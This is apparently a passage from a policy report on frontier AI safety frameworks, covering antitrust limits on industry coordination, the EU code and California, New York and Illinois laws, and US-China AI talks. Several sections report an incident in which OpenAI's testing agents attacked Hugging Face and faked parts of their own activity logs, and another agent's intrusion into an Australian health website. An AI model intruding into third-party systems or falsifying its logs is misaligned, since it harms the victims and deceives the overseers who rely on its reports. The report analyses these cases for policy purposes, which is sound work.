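| Both use the same test, and each decides alone what to do with the result | Fairly low, if other developers can use the test too |
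| Neither releases a model that adds more than 10 points | Higher, because they have agreed to withhold products |
| Neither releases any new model before March | Highest, because the delay doesn't depend on what a model can do |

A Supreme Court case from 1978 shows why good intentions may not be enough. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client chose an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh that argument, because the law treats competition as good and an industry can't decide otherwise for itself. Larch and Alder would do better to argue that a common test promotes competition by helping customers compare models than to argue that they make the public safer by competing less.

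The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes a group of unnamed antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation might deal with safety concerns within existing law. Another said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". A standards body would fit the first expert's suggestion and ease most of the second's concern if it admitted outsiders, published its reasons and left release decisions to each company.

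The companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. It would be sensible to do this before SAFA launches. Such a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, though. On 18 September subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow development, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Their evidence includes Amodei's public call for "coordinated pacing" and the other executives' endorsements. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing statutes, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, give only partial protection.

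The lawsuit may fail, since praising an essay is not the same as making an agreement, but it could still make SAFA more cautious about what it writes. None of SAFA's four reported tasks involves the pace of development or a common limit on release, and lawyers would probably advise the companies to keep avoiding those subjects. If so, antitrust law would push the industry to agree on methods and leave any common limits on development or release to governments. That division of labour is reasonable, but it depends on a government being willing to set those limits.

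### Slow standards and fast models

A standard that takes three years to develop looks too slow for this technology. If SC 42 had approved a project on biological testing in late 2023, when Anthropic's best models were the Claude 2 family, it would have published the standard on its usual schedule in late 2026, around the time of Claude Mythos 5.2. Any list of test questions from 2023 would probably have been out of date by then, like the quick weapons tests that Anthropic's models now mostly pass.

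Standards bodies have quicker options than a full standard. ISO can publish a technical specification, which requires less agreement, and revise it later. But even a one-year process would lag behind developers who replace models within months.

Outcome-based wording solves part of this. A standard could read "a novice with the model must not be substantially more likely to succeed than a novice without it", without naming a filter or a set of questions. That wording would have made sense in 2023 and still does. It also lets developers replace a weak safeguard with a better one, whereas a rule prescribing a particular filter obliges them to keep it even after attackers have learned to get round it.

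The wording doesn't specify how to measure the outcome. If each developer decides that for itself, the companies will have little in common beyond the wording, which is roughly the situation under the Seoul Commitments.

One solution is to split the rule in two. ISO could adopt the part that changes slowly, which would state the outcome, the number of participants, the treatment of uncertainty and the form of the report. A faster body could supply the tasks and replace them every six months. The Cato Institute suggests something similar, with independent technical organisations regularly updating evaluation standards and accredited evaluators applying them.

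Whoever replaces the tasks would then have much of the power to decide which models pass. Suppose the limit is 10 points and a model adds 12 points on the old tasks but 8 on the new ones. It would go from failing to passing without any change to the model or the standard. To prevent this, the testers would have to run several models on both sets of tasks and adjust the limit so that the new set is as strict as the old. If the new set consistently gave two thirds of the old gain, as it does here, the limit would have to fall from 10 points to about 6.7, and the model would still fail.

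People who design school examinations do this routinely, and SAFA, CAISI or the network of government institutes could learn to do it. The network has the advantage of not selling models. SAFA would have more money and better access, but each of its founders will usually have a model waiting for release when the new tasks arrive.

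## Laws that require a safety framework

A law can turn a voluntary safety framework into a legal duty by requiring developers to have a framework, cover certain subjects in it, follow it, and let an outsider audit whether they do. If a law only required a framework to exist, a developer could comply by publishing two pages about its values. If the law also listed subjects, the developer could write a strict framework and ignore it. A duty to follow the framework makes that illegal, but the state may never learn of a breach without an audit.

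| Law | Have a framework | Cover set subjects | Follow it | Independent audit | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, for companies that signed its code | Yes | Yes, in the most detail | Yes | No, but outsiders test many models | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Ten subjects | Yes | No | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Much as in California | Yes | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
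| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | Ten subjects | Yes | Every year | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Australia | Proposed | Undecided | Undecided | Proposed for models | Announced on 10 November without a draft bill |

None of the enacted laws sets a numerical limit on risk. Developers still choose their own thresholds.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

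The EU AI Act places four duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must evaluate the model, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act doesn't itself require a safety framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine laws, bills and voluntary texts, notes that the Act gives no details about how to comply.

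The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. In its Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to "adopting a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". They must define tiers of risk, explain which risks they accept and why, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. These requirements resemble paragraph IV of the Seoul Commitments, but the Code also requires signatories to send the framework to the Commission's AI Office.

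Signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. Mistral could therefore sign the code and still have no full public framework in mid-2026.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. None of the large Chinese developers had signed by then.

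A company that declines to sign the code has the same four duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. For signatories, the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing makes supervision more predictable but does not give a company immunity.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make sure that models already on the market before August 2025 comply.

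### California's SB 53

California requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislators wrote that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

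The ten subjects include thresholds, mitigations, the security of model weights, internal governance and the risks of using a model inside the company, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. For example, it could probably write that it rarely uses outside assessment.

The most important words in California's law are "comply with", because the Seoul signatories never explicitly promised to follow the frameworks they published. In California, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.0025 percent for one with revenue of $40 billion. The European maximum for the larger company would be $1.2 billion.

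A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can therefore punish a company for breaking a promise only if the company hasn't already withdrawn it. The law seems to allow changes like Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, which the company explained at length.

A version of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) would have required audits from 2030, but the final text does not require them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that without audits, enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect whistleblowers, and it requires developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But in August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan,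 who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends California's general approach, which is to ask companies to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, provided that companies report the most important events to the state.

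It did not require a report on the attack on Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a state emergency official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury;
- harm on the scale of the law's "catastrophic risk" (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage);
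- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of damage on that scale, so deception is the only ground that could arguably apply. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty. One could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't apply and that 700 agents hiding an attack shows increased risk. The state read its law more narrowly, and the attorney general has opened his own investigation.

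OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, so the request is some evidence that it now sees a use for legal requirements.

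### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators replaced much of the act's text with text from California's law. The New York law will also require large developers to publish and implement a safety framework. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days.

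The amendments also weakened the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that they cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. CSIS says legislators had already dropped third-party evaluation and whistleblower protections.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in early July 2026. According to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law requires large developers to "create, implement, publish, and annually update" a framework. It also requires annual independent audits, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that the law has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on the publication of their reports.

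The audit covers compliance, so, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it doesn't show that a developer's thresholds are strict enough. But this is the first of these laws to require regular checks by someone other than the developer.

### Australia's proposal and Britain's missing bill

The Australian government announced its plan on 10 November 2026, along with the findings of a review into an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that companies would have to "maintain and publish safety and security frameworks". They would also have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, rapidly notify the government of incidents and adapt to new standards. A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties".

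The government had not yet defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a reportable incident. It had also not said whether a company's report of its own failures could be used against it. Protecting companies from this encourages prompt reporting, but if the protection is too broad, a company could report a breach mainly to avoid a fine.

Britain was already planning a law in September 2024, when the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a bill to make companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body. The Tony Blair Institute supported binding duties but warned against copying the commitments into statute, because not all of them translate easily into legal requirements. A court would struggle to apply "as appropriate", for example. The government's AI update of September 2026 still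 listed no frontier AI bill, so Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, has no law that requires a developer to keep the commitments it made there.

### One framework for Brussels and Sacramento

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, has annual revenue of $2 billion and has signed the European code. It sells a model in California and Europe that was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and it wants to write a single framework.

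Larch can use much of the same text for both. It can describe its biological test, threshold, filters, weight security and responsible managers once. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found substantial overlap between companies' frameworks and the European code. The differences are mostly in what Larch must add and who it must send the text to.

| Subject | Sacramento | Brussels | What Larch can do |
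| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁵, or designated by the Commission | Apply the framework to its smaller models too |
| Risks | Weapons, serious crimes without human oversight, loss of control | Similar risks, plus large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights | Add the European risks |
| Outside testers | Disclose how far they took part | Use them unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or no qualified tester is available | Hire them |
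| Publication | Full framework, with explained redactions | Full framework to the AI Office, summary to the public where needed | Publish for California and send the unredacted text to Brussels |
| Changes | Publish with reasons within 30 days | Send the new version to the AI Office within 5 business days | Meet both deadlines |
| Incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Keep two reporting procedures |

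Suppose an agent running Larch's released model breaks into a hospital supplier and copies confidential records. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is $3 million. Under the European code, Larch would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but in California it would probably not have to report it.

Using a single document also lets California penalize a company for breaking promises that California doesn't require it to make. Suppose Larch writes, mainly to satisfy EU law, that outsiders will spend 20 days testing each model for biological risks. California doesn't require outside testing, but it can fine Larch for stopping after 10 days because it requires Larch to comply with what it wrote. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise Larch to publish a separate document for California with fewer promises. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December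 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company can have good reasons for this, but outsiders then have to work out which of its promises a court could enforce.

### What a technical standard counts for in law

The EU gives standards the most legal weight. If a developer follows a harmonised European standard, regulators presume it meets the duties the standard covers. No such standard exists yet for the most capable general-purpose models, so companies rely on the code, which helps them demonstrate compliance but doesn't create the same presumption.

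California only requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. Larch could cite an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in that description, but the certificate would not protect it from a fine. The same would be true of a testing standard from SAFA, the industry's planned standards body.

California officials may also accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's own, if it is at least equivalent. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required audits as rigorous as those Illinois requires. If Congress copied California's law, Illinois could therefore still require audits, unless Congress also overrode state law.

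### Can similar laws replace an international agreement?

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three American states have in effect created a national standard, because developers operate the same models everywhere in the country. The same could happen internationally. The Seoul signatories gave special roles to their home governments, but a country's law can apply to any company that sells there, including companies that never signed the commitments. Australia, for example, could regulate OpenAI without a treaty or American consent.

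CSIS attributes the similarity of these laws to "coevolution", rather than to other governments copying Brussels. The same companies, campaigners and researchers took part in several places. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the European code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and the California report that preceded SB 53. State lawmakers also coordinated their bills. Developing laws this way takes fewer resources than a summit, and each government can correct the last one's mistakes, as Illinois did with audits. Australia's review recommended considering mandatory reports on misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, which would cover the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed in California.

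But New York and Illinois settled their texts before that attack, when nobody had tested California's reporting rule on a serious case. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical. If their definitions of an incident are as similar, a similar attack in 2027 could go unreported in all three. The three laws also share a cutoff of 10²⁶ operations, which comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked by his successor. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above the cutoff and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Developers rarely publish these figures, so the true number above the cutoff is probably higher, but the American laws clearly cover fewer models than the European one.

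Copying laws also leaves out every government that doesn't legislate, including Britain's and, so far, the American federal government. CSIS notes that the Global South was absent from the process. The common template could also be undone in the United States. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override all three states' laws with one statute.

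Even identical laws wouldn't make governments share what they learn. California's law lets officials pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but it doesn't list foreign governments, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. If Larch's agents attacked companies in Sydney and Paris in the same week, the Australian and French governments might each receive a report about the victims in their own country and not know about the attack in the other. The early warning system in the Paris Call is meant to solve this problem, but governments would have to agree to build it.

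Controlling market access gives a government less power over models that a developer doesn't sell. The EU can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but if the developer trains it elsewhere and uses it only inside the company, the government of the country where the developer and its computers are located is best placed to stop it.

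## Cooperation between the United States and China on safety frameworks

The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, are a hard test of the claim that rivals can share written rules more easily than tests or infrastructure. Each accuses the other of using AI against it, and neither signed the Paris Call. Both have endorsed general texts, such as the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, but as far as outsiders know, their institutes have never tested a model together. This record fits the claim, but it would fit equally well if the two governments only ever agreed on texts that required nothing of them.

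### Chinese commitments and frameworks

The three Chinese signatories of the Seoul Commitments, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published no safety frameworks by December 2025. Chinese companies have made more of their safety promises domestically than internationally. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and can't do, and support safety research.

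Much of this matches the best practices that the Seoul signatories affirmed, but the Chinese commitments don't require a company to name a threshold or to stop when a model reaches it. DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, has therefore promised roughly the same best practices as Zhipu, but not the harder commitments on thresholds that Zhipu made in Seoul.

China's government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework is a catalogue of risks and countermeasures for everyone from developers to ordinary users. Despite the similar name, it serves a different purpose from a company's safety framework. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The risks range from biased training data to criminals seeking to build weapons and AI escaping human control. The second version grades risks by what people use a system for,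 how capable it is and how widely they use it, but does not quantify how much help with a weapon is too much.

Chinese officials do set figures for other kinds of content. Under TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services, a developer must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample. The committee lists the categories, which include discrimination and threats to state power, and the developer writes the questions. No American law sets a common pass mark of this kind. But a refusal rate is a poor measure of severe risk, and xAI's limit of 1 answer in 20 has the same weakness. The requirements also apply only to services for the Chinese public, so they do not cover a model that a company uses only in-house.

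The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025 is the closest Chinese equivalent to the frameworks of Anthropic or OpenAI. It was written by staff at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models.

### A Chinese framework beside the Seoul Commitments

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework |
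| --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own | The drafters propose "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings, in hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control |
| Halting | No development or deployment if mitigations can't keep risks below a threshold | Suspend development or deployment past a red line; add safeguards and restrict release past a yellow one |
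| Disclosure | Companies publish a framework and explain changes to it | Recommends transparency, but nobody has to publish anything |
| Outside checks | Companies explain whether outsiders take part | Recommends outside oversight, but gives no outsider a right to look |
| Who has promised to follow it | Twenty companies | Nobody, until a developer adopts it |

The Chinese text is more useful on thresholds because it proposes some. The two texts nearly agree on halting. The last row matters most because a strict rule doesn't restrain anyone if nobody has accepted it.

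Shanghai AI Laboratory has at least tried the framework out. In July 2025 its researchers reported that none of the recent models they tested, which came from several developers, had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. Anthropic later described the same difficulty with known weapons. Because researchers in both countries have found the same gap in the science, it is a natural subject for shared work, though it also means that neither side has a finished threshold to offer the other.

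Zhipu, a Chinese signatory of the Seoul Commitments, could use the framework to keep an overdue promise. If it adopted the red and yellow lines as its own and published how it tests for them, it would meet most of paragraph II of the commitments without copying from an American company's framework.

### Talks before 2026

President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul announcement. The American delegation complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on China's technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

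The one specific result of that period was an agreement between Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. The rule is narrow enough to understand at once. It is probably also shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because neither president is likely to have wanted to give a machine that decision. Neither side can check the other's compliance.

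Scientists have been much more productive than officials. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are unofficial meetings of Western and Chinese researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. They first met in England in October 2023. In Beijing the following March, participants proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval;
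- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can do any of this.

In Venice in September 2024, they added that a developer should have to show with high confidence that a model above certain thresholds is safe before deploying it. This is stricter than the Seoul Commitments, under which developers assess their own risks and don't have to convince anyone else.

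These participants could write something specific because they bound nobody by it. Still, the meetings are evidence about where the difficulty lies. If researchers from both countries can agree on a list of limits in a few days, the governments' failure to do so probably has less to do with what anyone knows than with what a government would have to give up. ("Substantially help" would of course need a great deal more work before anyone could test for it.)

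### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

The two governments returned to the subject in September 2026, this time through their trade negotiators. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the regular economic and trade consultations. The ministry said Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, according to 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

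Bessent said afterwards that he hoped to start discussing protocols so that both countries agree on the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors in cyberspace. In the same interview, covered in now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement at the White House that week. They established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which differ slightly. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council called it the AI Dialogue and said the exchange would take place "in November 2026".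 According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said that both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", which the Chinese version doesn't use.

Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks gives it a more regular venue than the Geneva arrangement, because both governments want the trade talks to continue. But the same people also negotiate tariffs, so either side could give up a safety measure in exchange for a concession on something else.

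The governments agreed to set up a channel before they had agreed on what counts as an incident, the reverse of the order one would expect if texts were the easiest thing to share. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on 17 November that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

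### Illustration: when a warning helps

Suppose AI agents running on American computers break into Chinese power companies. Officials in Beijing have to guess whether this is an accident at an American laboratory or a deliberate attack. Before they hear anything, they put the chance of a deliberate attack at 20 percent (an invented figure).

Let *a* be the share of accidents in which Washington sends a warning in time, and *f* the share of deliberate attacks in which it sends a false warning as cover. After a warning, the chance that the attack is deliberate is

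0.2*f* / (0.2*f* + 0.8*a*).

After silence, it is

0.2(1 − *f*) / (0.2(1 − *f*) + 0.8(1 − *a*)).

| Accidents that bring a timely warning (*a*) | Attacks that bring a false one (*f*) | Chance of an attack after a warning | Chance of an attack after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 50% | 14% | 38% |
| 80% | 5% | 2% | 54% |
| 20% | 5% | 6% | 23% |

If Beijing thinks Washington would often lie, a warning does little to reassure it. If Beijing trusts the warnings, they are very reassuring, but silence becomes alarming, and an American laboratory that hasn't noticed its own agents could make its government look guilty. In the third row, laboratories rarely notice their agents in time, so Beijing can infer little from silence.

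The third row may be the realistic one. OpenAI did not work out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the American government would have had nothing to send for most of a week. Governments can warn each other only as quickly as developers detect incidents. This is a good reason to pair a channel between governments with a rule for developers, such as a deadline for telling their home government, and with a way to make warnings hard to fake, such as attaching activity logs.

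### Whether the November exchange took place

In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange is close to what a shared safety framework would contain.

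Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Bessent was more specific on American television the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

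This would extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to all major military action, but it rests on one official's description. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks, and Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific military limits. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation once and leave the individual strikes to software, or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

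The presidents were willing to put a shared position on nuclear war in writing. On the same day in Shenzhen, they and the Russian president issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. The declaration repeated an old sentence, whereas a sentence on military AI would have been new.

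It is unclear whether the working dialogue under He and Bessent met again. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from 聯合新聞網, said both governments had confirmed a session for 27 November. No other outlet seems to have confirmed that date, and neither government appears to have described such a meeting afterwards. The same report gave the deadline as the end of the year, so a December session would meet that deadline but miss the one in the official texts.

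The presidents' hour of talks in Shenzhen counts as the promised exchange only on a generous reading. By early December there was no public sign that the two governments had defined an incident, named an office at either end of the channel, or exchanged testing methods, all of which would make the exchange useful.

### The case for starting with frameworks and incident definitions

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. The strongest argument for this is that both countries already have work to build on. American companies have safety frameworks, Chinese researchers have written one with similar parts, and employees of Huawei, Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the same list of research priorities in Singapore. Officials could compare these published documents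 without giving each other access to data centres or revealing secrets.

Incident definitions look even easier. Neither government wants the risks that Bessent named, since a runaway agent or a criminal with a hacking model can hurt either country. Both also gain from using the same definition, as in Illustration 1. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that nobody has yet worked out enough concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". Officials from the two countries could do that work together on paper, using invented incidents.

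A 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies is a decent precedent. Their ships had been colliding and harassing each other for years, and the two navies agreed on rules for close encounters and signals for announcing their intentions. The agreement didn't limit the size of either fleet. It survived because each navy could see at once whether the other was following the rules, and because officers met every year to go over the failures. An AI agreement could copy the annual review, but compliance would be much harder to see, because a government can't watch a model in another country's data centre the way it can watch an approaching destroyer.

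Starting with an easy subject may also build trust for later ones. George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, made this argument in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but his easy subject was farm trade, and he put AI among the contentious ones.

### The case against

The United States and China disagree about which institutions should govern AI. Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 that favours the United Nations and an equal voice for developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that included countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. China's position has obvious appeal for countries without a frontier developer,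 but the US government would be unlikely to accept a standard from a body in Shanghai, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept one from American companies. Direct talks let the two governments put off choosing an institution until the talks produce something that needs one.

A safety rule's content can favor one country as much as its institutional home can. If both governments banned training runs above a very large amount of computing power, American developers might have to cancel several planned runs, while Chinese developers, short of advanced chips, might have none to cancel. A ban on releasing the weights of models that can hack well would instead mainly restrain China, because many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, while most leading American ones sell access through their own servers. Each government can find a respectable safety rule that mostly binds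 the other's companies, and each will expect the other to propose one.

**A written promise may not hold once a party has reason to break it.** In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial gain. The security company FireEye then saw fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had already begun in 2014. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The case has both of the problems that Downs and colleagues would look for. The early compliance may have owed little to the promise, and there was little to prevent cheating when the interest in it returned. A promise about what a company does during training would be harder to check than one about hacking, because hacking has victims who may notice it.

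A channel can also fail, because a government that treats contact as a favour will withdraw it during a dispute, when the other side most needs it. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

Export controls work against this cooperation. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. On 4 December the Chinese foreign ministry condemned such controls as a "technological iron curtain". Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) adds that the latest restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models and that Beijing has proposed its own controls on Chinese AI tools capable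 of hacking. Depending on their wording, the proposed controls could stop Chinese developers from sending outsiders the models needed for a joint cyber test.

The export controls also undermine one of the better ways to verify an agreement, which is counting China's advanced chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he believes smugglers are moving computers with his company's chips. If the American government can't count the chips in China, it can't confirm that China is keeping to a limit on their use. A Chinese official asked to help with the count would reasonably suspect that the United States wanted it for the next round of restrictions.

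**Officials think safety rules would slow the United States down.** Trump told reporters on 20 November that the two countries could set safeguards together, but he also said that "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times). At the summit in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent calls that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. An official who believes this will readily accept a phone line but hardly any limit on releases. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, also thinks the United States is trying to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

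These objections apply much more strongly to shared thresholds than to incident definitions. A common definition of an incident doesn't slow a laboratory down, doesn't require counting chips and favours neither country's business model. If officials can't agree on even that in the dialogue, an overly ambitious choice of subject can't explain the failure.

### Which events would count

The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the two governments published a definition of an incident, with a few worked examples and a named office on each side, that would be good evidence for starting with written rules. Another statement that humans should control AI would add almost nothing, since both governments have already agreed to that.

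A real accident would test the channel better than any summit. If an American company's agents entered Chinese systems, or the reverse, the responsible government could use the channel to send a warning that the other could confirm, which no declaration has achieved. The sceptics would have the stronger case if the victim learned of the accident from the press, or if Beijing or Washington had already suspended the dialogue over chips or Taiwan.

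For safety frameworks, the main thing to watch is how individual companies behave. If Zhipu published thresholds, had an outsider test a model against them and then delayed a release because of the result, it would be hard to keep claiming that Chinese developers sign commitments without acting on them. A comparable sign on the American side would be the US government keeping a rule after learning that Chinese developers had broken theirs, although that is also when critics could most easily argue that the rule slows American developers.

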